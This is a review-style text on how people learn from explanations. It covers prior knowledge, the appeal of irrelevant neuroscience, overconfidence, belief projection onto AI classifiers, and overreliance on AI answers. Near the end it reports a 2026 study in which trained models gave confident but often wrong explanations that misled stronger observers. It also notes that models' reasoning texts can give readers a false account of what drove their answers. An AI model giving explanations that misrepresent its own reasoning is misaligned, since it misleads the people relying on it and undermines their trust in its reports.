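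Kuldas and colleagues describe a study in which students with more prior knowledge learned better when they tried a problem before seeing a worked example, while students with less learned better in the opposite order. A knowledgeable student who fails at one step knows which part of the example to study, but a beginner may not know where they went wrong. Renkl and colleagues proposed moving gradually between the two orders by leaving out more and more steps of each worked example until the learner solves the whole problem alone.

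### Producing an explanation compared with receiving one

Meta-analyses, like the individual studies described earlier, disagree about whether learners gain more from explaining material themselves or from being given explanations. Across six comparisons with 573 learners in the 2018 meta-analysis, people who explained the material themselves did better by 0.35 standard deviations than people who received scripted explanations of the same points. That is about half their advantage over people who received no extra explanation (0.67), so part of the usual benefit of self-explanation may come from the content that an explanation adds. But the 2010 meta-analysis found no average difference in its six studies comparing self-explanations with given ones, all of which used worked examples. With so few studies, a handful of unusual results could produce either finding.

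The quality of the self-explanations may account for much of the disagreement. In Brown and Kane (1988), which favoured self-explanation, all but 2 of 21 preschool children could give a reasonable explanation, and neither of those two applied the lesson to a new problem. Cho and Jonassen (2012) found no such advantage among high-school students studying biology diagrams, who often gave wrong or one-sided explanations or failed to draw any inference. On this evidence, people gain from explaining something themselves if they can do it reasonably well, and those who can't do at least as well with someone else's explanation.

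Beginners may often do better receiving explanations and more advanced students producing them, but the evidence for this is indirect. Brown and Kane studied preschoolers and Cho and Jonassen studied high school students, so the difficulty of the material for the learner matters, rather than the amount of schooling. The studies also differed in subject, prompts and the explanations they provided, any of which could have affected the results.

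Combining provided explanations with self-explanation doesn't always help either. Gerjets, Scheiter and Catrambone (2006) gave college students worked examples in probability that already contained explanations. Students who also had to explain the examples themselves did worse on new problems than students who didn't, perhaps because they were repeating explanations already in the text. In other cases, either kind of explanation seems to be enough. *A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025) analyzed 177 effect sizes from 42 papers on learning from examples that contain someone else's mistakes. It found that these examples were more useful when learners either explained the error or received an explanation of it than when they had no explanation.

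### Knowing more is different from learning more

Studies of prior knowledge can seem to contradict each other because they measure different things. Suppose three students take the same test before and after a lesson. The scores are invented.

| Student | Before (%) | After (%) | Points gained | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 20 | 25% |
| B | 40 | 60 | 20 | 33% |
| C | 60 | 80 | 20 | 50% |

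The first score perfectly predicts the order of the students on the second test, but not how many points each student gained. The last column shows the normalised gain, which is the points a student gained divided by the points the student could have gained. This is 20 out of 80 for student A and 20 out of 40 for student C. Researchers use this measure because students who start with high scores have less room to improve, but it can exaggerate how well those students did. Here it makes student C look like the best learner, although all three gained 20 points.

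Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues (2021), in *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning*, applied this distinction to 493 studies with 126,050 participants. On a scale from −1 to 1, prior knowledge correlated at 0.53 with knowledge after learning, making it one of the strongest known predictors of achievement. Its average correlation with normalised gains was −0.06, indistinguishable from zero. Its correlation with points gained was −0.26, probably in part because the most knowledgeable learners had less room to improve. Many researchers, including some of this team in earlier work, had treated the 0.53 correlation as evidence that knowledge helps people learn, but it would be just as high if nobody had learned anything.

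Prior knowledge may affect learning even if its correlation with normalised gains averages zero. The results varied so much that Simonsmeier and colleagues would expect the correlation in a new study to fall anywhere between −0.69 and 0.62. They offer two possible reasons why it was often near zero. Prior knowledge may help in some ways and hinder in others, so that the effects partly cancel, or learners may need only a certain amount of it. For example, a child who doesn't understand whole numbers can't learn to add fractions, but among children who do, being slightly faster at arithmetic may make no difference.

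Part of the variation was related to how much the teaching demanded of learners. When it demanded more, those who already knew more tended to gain more, and when it demanded less, those who knew less tended to catch up. Neither tendency was quite significant by itself, but the difference between them was. This is roughly what we would expect from the expertise reversal effect. A bare request to explain demands much more of learners than a full explanation does, so the request would favour knowledgeable learners and the explanation would favour beginners. However, few of these studies were about explanations, and none of those that measured gains had randomly assigned people to have more or less knowledge.

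*Prior Knowledge and Integrated Metacognitive Support in Hypermedia Learning*, a more recent study of learning from linked online material, shows both patterns in the same group of learners. Prior knowledge predicted their scores afterwards but not how much of the possible improvement they made. Help with managing their own study improved every outcome, and it improved comprehension more for those who started with less knowledge.

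### Having a lot of knowledge and having true knowledge

All these measures are of how much people know, but prior knowledge also includes false beliefs. Simonsmeier and colleagues therefore separated the results for correct knowledge from those for incorrect knowledge. The next table shows how strongly each kind predicted what people knew or believed afterwards.

| Before learning | Correlation with correct knowledge afterwards | Correlation with incorrect knowledge afterwards |
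|---|---|---|
| Correct knowledge | 0.53 | −0.44 |
| Incorrect knowledge | −0.47 | 0.57 |

People who started with more correct knowledge also ended with more of it, and the same was true of incorrect knowledge. The amount of prior knowledge would therefore be a poor guide to accuracy unless we also know whether that knowledge is correct.

The evidence on incorrect knowledge is weaker than the table suggests. Only 3% of the results involved any measure of it, and these measures included simple error rates, so someone who guessed wrong out of ignorance could count the same as someone with a firm false belief. On many tests, the number of wrong answers is the total minus the number of right ones, so the negative correlations follow automatically from the positive ones. None of the studies of incorrect knowledge reported gains, so we can't tell from them whether people with false beliefs learned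 less or merely started further behind.

The lack of such studies also affects another conclusion of the meta-analysis. If true beliefs help learning and false ones hinder it, the correlations between prior knowledge and gains might form two clusters, one positive and one negative. Simonsmeier and colleagues found only one cluster, around zero, and took this as evidence against such a simple division. But all those correlations came from measures of correct knowledge, so a cluster for false beliefs was unlikely to appear.

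Correct prior knowledge doesn't always help. Children who know whole numbers well are used to there being no number between 3 and 4, which can make it harder for them to grasp that there is always another fraction between any two fractions. Experienced problem-solvers can also miss a better method because they look first for what has worked before.

In 2021, the psychologist Garvin Brod proposed three conditions for prior knowledge to help people learn. It has to be activated (brought to mind), relevant to the new material, and congruent (in agreement) with that material. With the Outdoor and Indoor robots, for example, explaining seems to have activated knowledge that everybody already had. When children learn about fractions, their whole-number knowledge, though true, is not congruent with the new material.

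These conditions help explain the conflicting results. Two learners with the same test score may differ in whether they think of what they know at the right moment and whether that knowledge agrees with the lesson. Asking learners to explain can bring knowledge to mind, which helps if the knowledge agrees with the lesson and may hinder if it doesn't. The expertise reversal effect also depends on whether the explanation adds anything to what the learner knows. An advanced student's knowledge may meet all three conditions, which makes the explanation redundant.

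A high score doesn't guarantee that a learner already understands what an explanation covers. The girl in the circulation study knew a lot about blood vessels and valves, but she thought the heart did the work of the lungs. She might have seemed ready for a shorter text, but cutting the explanation of what the lungs do would have removed the part she most needed.

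## How does knowledge affect which explanations people find convincing?

The girl who thought the heart cleaned the blood would probably not have asked what the lungs do, because her own account made sense to her. People tend to stop looking for an explanation once they have one that satisfies them. So it matters how closely their satisfaction matches the explanation's quality, and whether the match is closer in people who know the subject. Most of the evidence comes from studies in which people rated explanations that researchers had written, rather than their own. These studies measured how good the explanations seemed, not what people learned from them.

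### Brain scans that explain nothing

In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of 18 psychological findings from −3 to +3. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", which is that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation attributed this to people's trouble taking the point of view of someone who knows less. The bad one only restated the finding, by stating that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Each explanation also had a second version, which added the logically irrelevant claim that brain scans had shown the curse to be caused by circuits in the frontal lobe.

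The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results. All three groups rated good explanations above bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students, but not to experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when they contained it.

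The extra words also made the explanations longer, and *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* reports a study of 322 people who found longer explanations more satisfying. But several experiments found that neuroscience had an effect beyond that of length. Pictures of brains don't seem to be necessary for the effect, since *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”* finds little evidence that they have any unusual influence.

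Hopkins and colleagues proposed in 2016 that people are drawn to reductive explanations, which account for something by its more basic parts, as when a biologist explains a cell's behavior by its chemistry. They found that reductive details made explanations more appealing in several sciences, including psychology, even when the details were irrelevant. People who had taken science courses or scored higher on scientific literacy were better at telling good explanations from bad ones.

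A 2024 meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, covering 60 experiments and 13,800 participants, found that including neuroscience in an explanation has a small but reliable effect on how convincing laypeople find it.

### How much knowledge it takes to resist

Väth and colleagues tested the role of expertise more directly, in an online study of 430 people ranging from people without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Each person rated up to four explanations. Less expert people rated explanations higher when they included irrelevant neuroscience, while the most expert rated them lower. The next table converts the coefficients of the study's statistical model into odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means the neuroscience doubled the odds of a higher rating.

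| Highest qualification | Effect of irrelevant neuroscience on the odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|
| No high school diploma | × 2.7 |
| High school diploma | × 2.0 |
| General university degree | × 1.5 |
| Natural science degree | × 1.1 |
| PhD in neuroscience or a related field | × 0.8 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | × 0.6 |

In the same model, giving a reason instead of repeating the finding also multiplied the odds by 2.0. So for people with only a high school diploma, an irrelevant sentence about the brain made an explanation more convincing by about as much as an actual reason did. The estimates in individual rows are less certain than the trend, because the model assumes the effect changes steadily from one level to the next. The groups may also have differed in more than their knowledge, as in the early classroom studies.

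Expertise did not reliably widen the gap between ratings of good and bad explanations. Over the whole sample, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, and even some experts gave two or three points to an explanation that only repeated the finding. Väth and colleagues suggest that experts may overestimate how well they understand a subject. The materials may also have contributed, since ratings varied as much between the 18 findings as between good and bad explanations. In a 2019 study by Hopkins and colleagues, experts distinguished the two much more clearly, giving good explanations an average of 1.53 and bad ones −0.66.

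A little training may sometimes be enough to keep neuroscience from making an explanation more convincing. Väth and colleagues also report ratings from 887 biology and biochemistry students, who judged only the "curse of knowledge" explanations, on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered these students' average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly changed that of the bad one. The pattern became stable only after about 400 students had taken part, which is a reason for caution about the original study's results from 22 students.

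It makes sense that knowledge would help more with the irrelevant neuroscience than with the circular explanations. Any careful reader can notice that a sentence repeats what it is supposed to explain, but a reader needs some idea of what a useful remark about the frontal lobe would be to see that this one adds nothing.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also overestimate how well they can explain things. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood how things such as zippers and speedometers work. After writing the most detailed explanations they could of some of these, the participants rated their understanding of them lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It occurs with devices and with natural phenomena such as earthquakes, but apparently not with facts such as the names of capital cities, which suggests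 that it is more than general overconfidence.

One proposed cause is that people mistake seeing a device's parts, or knowing its purpose, for knowing how it works. Another is that they count information they could easily look up as knowledge they already have.

Explaining reduced confidence here but increased it in the studies of firefighters and football games, perhaps because the tasks differed. Participants in those studies made a case for one outcome, which takes only a few plausible reasons. Someone explaining how a zipper works has to describe how moving the slider locks the teeth, and may notice that a step is missing.

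Later experiments replicated the drop in ratings but made it harder to interpret. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, had 240 people rate how well they understood six devices, explain one of them, and then rate all six again. Ratings fell for the device they had explained, but also for the other five. Struggling to explain a zipper doesn't show someone how well they understand a speedometer, so at least part of the drop seems to be a general loss of confidence.

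Part of the drop in people's ratings of their own knowledge may come from being asked twice, because people often give lower ratings the second time they answer the same question. Meyers and colleagues therefore ran two further experiments with a comparison group that copied out a text. Explaining still made people report knowing less, even about unrelated things. Roeder and Nelson describe similar results for government policies in an unpublished 2015 manuscript, but their evidence is mixed on whether explaining a policy lowers people's confidence about that policy more than about others.

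Knowing more may not reduce the illusion, which is the gap between what people claim they can explain and what they can actually explain. Experts can explain more than beginners, but they may also claim to be able to explain more. Fisher and Keil (2016) described a "curse of expertise", in which experts overestimate their knowledge of their own specialism, and *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues on philosophical grounds that scientists may be affected too.

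### Simplicity, breadth and fit

People who can't check whether an explanation is true can still judge it by its form. They may conclude that a hypothesis is probably true because it would explain the facts best, which philosophers call inference to the best explanation. Lombrozo and Vasilyeva, in *Causal Explanation*, review evidence that people reason this way and that doing so can lead them to misjudge how probable a hypothesis is.

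In a 2007 experiment, Lombrozo asked people to diagnose an alien with two symptoms. One disease could cause both, or two diseases could cause one each. For example, if the single disease affects 1 alien in 1,000 and the other two each affect 1 in 20 independently, 1 alien in 400 has both of the others (1/20 × 1/20), so the two-disease explanation is 2.5 times as likely. A substantial share of participants chose the single disease even when the rates made two diseases more likely. They stopped preferring it when Lombrozo told them explicitly that the two-disease explanation was the most likely to be true.

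People seem to judge an explanation's simplicity by how many of its causes are left unexplained, rather than by how many causes it has. For example, one doctor might blame a patient's symptoms on pneumonia and a sarcoma, while another blames them on pneumonia, a sarcoma and HIV, which contributed to both. The second doctor names more causes but leaves only HIV unexplained, while the first leaves two diseases unexplained. Pacer and Lombrozo compared the two measures and found that people preferred explanations with fewer unexplained causes. They found no evidence that the total number of causes mattered.

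The appeal of a broad explanation depends on whether anyone has checked the extra cases it covers. Explainers in the robot experiments looked for patterns that fitted every robot they could see. But Khemlani, Sussman and Oppenheimer (2011) found that people are wary of explanations that predict something unverified. For example, two equally common diseases might both cause a patient's rash, but one would also lower the level of a mineral in the blood. If nobody has measured the mineral, the rash is the only evidence, and the two diseases remain equally likely. People nevertheless judged the disease with fewer predictions to be more likely. This is in some tension with the idea that a pattern explains better the more unseen cases it covers.

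Explanations also seem better to people when they agree with what those people already believe, as the robot experiment with hidden features suggested. Other preferences have even less to do with evidence. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites research in which people liked explanations that gave natural events a purpose, or that added a label for the thing explained without explaining it.

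### Why complex explanations sometimes win

Most of the research on simplicity used invented diseases, toys or plants. Zemla and colleagues (2017) instead took questions and answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum, such as why college tuition has gone up and why trained doctors catch Ebola from their patients. Participants rated the quality of each answer and 20 other features. According to the Psychonomic Society's *The Progress of Understanding Explanations*, they thought more complex answers were better. They gave higher ratings to answers with more mechanisms and more detail, and to answers whose parts fitted together well and whose writer seemed to be an expert.

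Zemla and colleagues suggest that whether adding causes improves an explanation depends on how reliably each cause produces its effect. If a cause always works, a second one adds nothing. But if several independent causes each have a 50% chance of raising tuition, the chance of an increase is 75% with two causes and 87.5% with three. The causes of real events are usually unreliable in this way, so an explanation with several causes can make an event less surprising.

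These figures leave out how likely the explanation itself is to be true. Each additional cause makes the event more probable if the explanation is true, but it is also one more thing that has to be true. Someone who is 80% sure of each of three independent claims should be only about 51% sure of all three. A reader who judges a long explanation by how well it would account for the facts, without considering how likely its parts are, will tend to overrate it.

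Johnson (2017), in *Cognition as Sense-Making*, argues that people use some rules of thumb that favour simple explanations and others that favour complex ones, with the balance depending on context. This account fits both sets of findings, but makes it harder to predict which explanation people will like in a new case.

### Is satisfaction a useful guide anyway?

Despite these errors, satisfaction may still be a good guide in general. Lombrozo and Liquin (2023), in *Explanation Is Effective Because It Is Selective*, argue that people learn effectively partly because they are selective about which questions they ask and which answers they accept. In the research they review, people were more curious about a "why" question when they expected the answer to teach them something useful, and more satisfied with an explanation when it seemed to support useful learning. Lombrozo and Liquin accept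 that these impressions are imperfect. Lombrozo has compared errors in explanation to visual illusions, which researchers can use to learn why people normally see accurately.

On this view, even the preference for explanations that mention neuroscience could be sensible most of the time. When a knowledgeable person mentions a brain circuit, it is usually relevant, so a reader who assumes so will usually be right. Weisberg and colleagues deliberately added neuroscience that was irrelevant. Novices also consistently preferred real reasons to repetitions, so their satisfaction was still some guide to an explanation's quality.

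Lombrozo and Liquin rely on whether an explanation *seems* to support useful learning, but how it seems depends on what the reader knows. A neuroscientist can reject an explanation because it conflicts with what they know about the frontal lobe, or because the frontal lobe is irrelevant. A non-expert has fewer beliefs to check an explanation against, and has to rely more on length, coherence, detail and signs of expertise. These features are informative only as long as good explanations have them more often than bad ones. A language model can produce fluent technical detail for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, which would make these features less informative.

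This argument goes somewhat beyond the experiments. The bad explanations in the neuroscience studies were circular, but the findings they were meant to explain were presented as fact. Someone who liked a bad explanation therefore wasted some attention but didn't necessarily come to believe anything false. Väth and colleagues and Weisberg did not test whether non-experts are as easily satisfied by explanations of wrong answers.

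### What doctors and patients want from AI

*Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a study in which physicians and people without medical expertise, standing in for patients, judged explanations of a medical AI's conclusions in clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations that gave causes and mechanisms, but the patients' stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for the AI to reach another conclusion.

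A patient might reasonably prefer a counterfactual explanation, which says what would change the diagnosis, even if it doesn't work better than other explanations. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites one study in which counterfactual explanations increased satisfaction and trust without significantly helping people predict outcomes, and others in which they improved comprehension without always increasing satisfaction.

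Clinicians often want something they can compare with their own opinion. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) follows a team that built a system to estimate infants' risk of cerebral palsy. The developers first showed clinicians only the predictions to find out what they would ask, expecting requests for technical details of how the system worked. But when the system gave an 8% risk for an infant in whom three clinicians had just found no signs of the condition, two of them went straight to the last 30 seconds of the recording, where the system had indicated a higher risk, and compared what they saw with what it had detected. Making this comparison required knowing what to look for, which a parent might not.

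When people compare an explanation with their own opinion, they can also end up looking for agreement. In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, seven clinicians wanted explanations that fitted their mental model, and a senior doctor preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth". Four clinicians talked about explanations that could either reinforce or challenge their view.

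Medical training doesn't guarantee that doctors will catch an AI's mistake, either. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, and 88% agreed that it was important for an AI to explain its diagnosis. The physicians gave the best ratings to a written report combined with a box marking the relevant part of the image. But across all the kinds of explanation in the survey, half of the physicians trusted false diagnoses.

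## How do people's own beliefs shape what they take from a machine's explanation?

To catch a false diagnosis, a physician needs some idea of how an AI reaches its answers and when it is likely to go wrong. Most people know little about this. Research on image classifiers suggests that, unless they have a reason to think otherwise, people expect the machine to give the answer they would give themselves, which researchers call belief projection. In all of this research, people are given explanations rather than asked to produce their own.

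### Predicting a classifier's mistakes

For *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) studied 631 people online. Each person saw 150 photographs and guessed which of two labels, such as "barn" or "flagpole", a "robot" had given each photograph. The robot was ResNet-50, a program that sorts photographs into categories. The researchers chose 50 photographs that it had labelled correctly and 100 that it had labelled wrongly. Participants knew that it sometimes made mistakes, but they never learned whether their guesses were right.

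People recognise most everyday objects easily, so someone who assumed that the classifier saw what they saw would nearly always predict the correct label. Someone who always did so would be right about all 50 of the classifier's correct answers and none of its 100 mistakes. The 76 people who saw only the photographs and labels strongly tended to predict this way, anticipating 85% of the correct answers but only 33% of the mistakes. Overall they did no better than a coin flip, getting about half of their predictions right.

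The pattern was stronger when the categories were familiar. Participants were then better at predicting the classifier's correct answers and worse at predicting its mistakes, apparently because they expected it to be right about cases they found easy themselves.

### What the explanations changed

Some participants also saw saliency maps, which mark the regions of a photograph that most influenced the classifier's answer. To make each map, the researchers covered the photograph with 1,000 random masks, one at a time, and recorded the probability the classifier gave its label with each mask. They then averaged the masks, giving more weight to those that kept the probability high, so that the most influential regions stood out. The maps show which regions influenced the answer, but not why.

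Other participants saw four example photographs from the classifier's training data, two from each category, and some saw both examples and maps. The researchers chose the examples by Bayesian teaching, which selects examples by estimating what a learner would conclude from them. Here the learner was a computer model based on the same classifier. For each photograph, the researchers searched about a million sets of four examples and calculated how likely the model was to choose the classifier's label after comparing the photograph with each set. For instance, if the photograph matched the flagpole examples nine times as well as the barn examples, the model would give "flagpole" a probability of 90%. Sets that gave the classifier's label a probability above 80% counted as helpful. For comparison, some participants saw "random" sets, whose probabilities ranged from 0 to 100%, so some pointed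 to the wrong answer.

The next table converts the study's coefficients into odds ratios for correctly predicting what the classifier said.

| Comparison | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps against no maps | × 0.57 | × 1.54 |
| Helpful examples against random ones | × 2.16 | × 1.06 (could be chance) |

Maps helped people predict the classifier's mistakes but made them worse at predicting its correct answers. Helpful examples worked better than random ones when the classifier was right, and examples were most useful for unfamiliar categories. For example, they may have shown people what the less familiar of two terrier breeds looks like.

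The maps weakened the link between familiarity and people's predictions, which is consistent with Yang and colleagues' conclusion that explanations reduce belief projection. But the maps also lowered the odds that people would predict that the classifier would choose the correct label, by 43% when it was right and by 35% when it was wrong. They seem to have made people more suspicious of the classifier in general, without making them much better at telling which photographs it had mislabelled.

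General suspicion is useful only if mistakes are common. People who saw both maps and helpful examples predicted 44% of the classifier's mistakes and 79% of its correct answers, which raised their overall score to 55% because the classifier was wrong on two thirds of the photographs. If the classifier had been right 90% of the time and people had predicted its mistakes and correct answers at the same rates, they would have scored 80% without explanations and 75% with them. By this calculation, the explanations improve the overall score only if the classifier is wrong more than about 36% of the time.

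### A formula for reading a saliency map

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turned belief projection into a theory that predicts people's guesses. It assumes that a user starts with a belief about what the machine said, which by default is the user's own view of the picture. The user then compares the machine's map with the map they would have drawn to justify each possible answer. A map counts in favour of an answer to the degree that it resembles the user's own map for that answer. Bayes' rule combines the two:

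probability of an answer after seeing the map = (prior belief × weight) ÷ (the sum of prior belief × weight over all the possible answers)

weight = exp(−λ × distance)

The distance is 1 minus the similarity of the two maps. It is 0 when they mark the same regions equally strongly and 1 when they don't overlap at all. The number λ sets how quickly the weight shrinks as the distance grows. The exponential form comes from a law that the psychologist Shepard proposed in 1987, according to which people become rapidly less willing to treat two things alike as the things become less similar. (The paper also multiplies every weight by λ, but this cancels out.)

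Suppose a user thinks there is an 80% chance that a picture shows a cat and a 20% chance that it shows a dog. The machine's map marks mainly the muzzle, which is closer to what the user would have marked for "dog" than for "cat". The distances below are invented, and λ is 4.

| Answer | Prior belief | Distance | Weight | Belief × weight | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.073 | 35% |
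| Dog | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.134 | 65% |

The user now thinks that the machine probably said "dog", although they may still be 80% sure that the animal is a cat. A user who had been 99% sure of "cat" would, after seeing the same map, think there was only about a 7% chance that the machine said "dog". Two people can therefore look at the same explanation and reach opposite conclusions about what the machine said.

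The formula depends only on the difference between the two distances. A map that marks the animal's whole face might resemble the user's "cat" and "dog" maps equally, and it would then change nothing, however accurately it showed what the machine used. The same is true of a map that marks only the carpet, which resembles neither. Yet a person who saw the carpet map might reasonably suspect that the machine had gone wrong, and the formula can't represent this suspicion.

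### How well the formula fits

To test the theory, Yang and colleagues used 89 photographs, 30 that ResNet-50 had labelled correctly and 59 that it had labelled wrongly. Forty-one people guessed the classifier's labels without maps, and the researchers used their average guesses as the prior beliefs. Another 137 people marked the regions they thought mattered for one of the two labels, and the researchers used these markings as the maps people would have drawn. They then tried to predict the guesses of 46 other people who had seen the machine's maps.

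| Correct predictions of the classifier's label | Without maps | With maps | Theory's prediction with maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier wrong | 33% | 47% | 45% |
| Classifier right | 86% | 83% | 84% |

The theory's predictions came close to the observed figures, although it used no information about whether the classifier was right. Across the photographs, its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with people's guesses, and it captured many of the 33 cases in which the map made people's predictions worse.

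That correlation makes the theory look better than it is, because guesses made without maps would also resemble guesses made with them. A fairer test is to compare the theory with a model that uses only the prior beliefs. The full theory's mean squared error was lower by 0.014 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.024), which is about the reduction you would get if a typical error fell from 19 percentage points to 15. So including the comparison of maps improves the predictions, but people's expectations before they see a map already account for much of what they say afterwards.

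The researchers averaged both the prior beliefs and the drawn maps over groups of people, so the results support the theory as an account of how people respond on average. They don't show that one person's unusual beliefs lead that person to an unusual reading of a map.

Both studies also used everyday pictures, which most people can label themselves. Someone looking at a medical scan they can't interpret has no firm view to project and no map of their own to compare with the machine's. In the 2021 study, maps helped people spot mistakes most when they knew the categories well, which suggests that non-experts would benefit least.

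The researchers asked people what the machine would say, not what was true. Knowing what the machine will say reveals a mistake only to someone who already knows the right answer. For example, a user who can't tell cats from dogs may predict perfectly when the machine will call a cat a dog, and still believe it.

### Projection or confidence in the machine?

People may have predicted correct labels because they expect computers to be right, rather than because they expect computers to agree with them. On an easy photograph, both expectations lead to the same guess. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people tended to overestimate how well AI systems would perform relative to themselves. Projecting their own beliefs onto the AI would not by itself explain this.

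He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, separated the two possibilities by using choices with no correct answer. For example, they asked 300 people how many of 100 tokens they would bet on a 35% chance of tripling them, then asked them to predict what GPT-4o, a language model, would do on a user's behalf. On average, people bet 32 tokens and predicted that the model would bet 36, but it bet 12. When they could give some of 100 tokens to a stranger, they gave 27 and predicted that the model would give 32, but it gave 49.

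People also expected the model to share their own preferences. For each extra token a person staked on the bet, they predicted that the model would stake 0.37 tokens more. All nine choices showed some link between people's own preferences and their predictions, and generous people expected the model to be generous even in a choice they hadn't faced themselves. Confidence that the machine will be right can't easily explain this, because people with different preferences expected the same model to choose differently. People who used AI more were no better at predicting the model's choices.

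The habit may not be specific to machines. When He and colleagues asked another 300 people to predict other participants' choices, these people projected their own preferences about as strongly. That fits the claim by Yang and colleagues that people reason about AI as they reason about other people. But nobody in these experiments saw an explanation, so the experiments support the theory's starting point but don't test the rest of it.

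People also project their own sense of difficulty onto AI. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave school mathematics problems to an early version of ChatGPT, which solved 82% of them, while people solved 67%. ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem, but participants expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard.

In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux let 117 participants practise assigning easy and hard problems to either people or an AI. People did better on the easy problems and the AI on the hard ones. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up assigning it both kinds of problem, compared with 15% when it was presented as a nameless black box. Explanations in fluent prose may also make a machine seem more human and so encourage projection, but the experiment did not test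 explanations.

### Explanations written by language models

When a language model explains an answer, readers must use their own knowledge to work out what the explanation implies. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that is asked whether dolphins swim and answers yes, because all aquatic animals swim. A reader who knows that starfish live in water will expect the model to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was right. Counterfactual simulatability measures how well an explanation helps someone predict a model's answers to altered versions of the original question.

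In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict answers from GPT-4, by then an old model. The volunteers saw its answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without its explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help, but the accuracy gain amounts to about 15 more correct predictions in 700 and could be due to chance. Confidence rose much more, although seeing the questions a second time may have contributed.

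The volunteers did best when an explanation stated a rule that applied directly to the new question. Other explanations misled them. After reading one that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, a volunteer wrongly expected the model to call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this case to illustrate how a persuasive detail can lead people to abandon a correct first guess.

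Newer models' explanations are not clearly more useful for predicting what the models will do. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested a small and a large Qwen model and found that their ordinary explanations did not help observers predict their behaviour. After training, the models' explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. However, the observers were also language models, which may be poor substitutes for human readers. In the GPT-4 study, a language model's predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions.

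Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers can easily take this text as a record of how the model reached its conclusion. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences influenced later ones. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time from the reasoning of two models, had the model generate the next step again, and counted the deleted sentence as influential if the meaning of that step changed. Eighty people with university degrees then tried to pick the influential sentence from four options in each of 50 questions.

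Readers chose the correct sentence 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. On half the questions, at least 50% of readers chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct only about 40% of the time. For one of the two models, individual accuracy was 21%, which is below chance and suggests that readers' expectations led them to the wrong sentence.

In an example from the study, a model works out how far James runs if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. It writes that each sprint is 60 metres. The sentence that led it to write this was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step, though a reader would naturally choose an earlier sentence that restates the problem. The model could still read the distance in the original question, so it didn't need the restatement. A reader who chose the restatement would have mistaken a sentence that justifies the step for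 the one that led the model to write it. Belief projection would produce the same mistake, because readers who imagine themselves solving the problem will look for the sentence they would have relied on.

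## Do machine explanations help non-experts tell right answers from wrong ones?

Someone who no longer assumes that a machine shares their beliefs may predict its answers well and still not know which are right. Telling which are right is the more pressing problem for non-experts, who can't readily check an answer from their own knowledge of the subject. Researchers study this problem by showing people an AI system's answers, with or without explanations, and asking them to decide what the right answer is, so all the evidence concerns explanations people are given. The obvious way to measure the benefit of these explanations is to count how many questions people get right, but this count can hide a loss.

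### How accuracy can rise while people catch fewer errors

Suppose people answer 100 yes-or-no questions with help from an AI that is right about 70 of them. The figures are invented.

| | Answer alone | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 70) | 52.5 (75%) | 63 (90%) |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | 12 (40%) | 19.5 (65%) |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 30) | 18 (60%) | 10.5 (35%) |
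| People's accuracy | 70.5% | 73.5% |

Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question leaves the right one, so accuracy is the sum of the first and third rows. Explanations raise accuracy by three points, but people catch 10.5 of the AI's 30 errors with explanations, compared with 18 without them. Overreliance, which means accepting a machine's answer when it is wrong, rises from 40% to 65%.

Whether accuracy rises at all depends on how often the AI is right:

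change in accuracy = (share of answers that are right × rise in acceptance of right answers) − (share that are wrong × rise in acceptance of wrong answers)

In the example, the explanations raise accuracy by 0.7 × 15 − 0.3 × 25, or 3 points. If the AI were right only half the time, the same explanations would lower accuracy by 5 points. They have no net effect when the AI is right 62.5% of the time.

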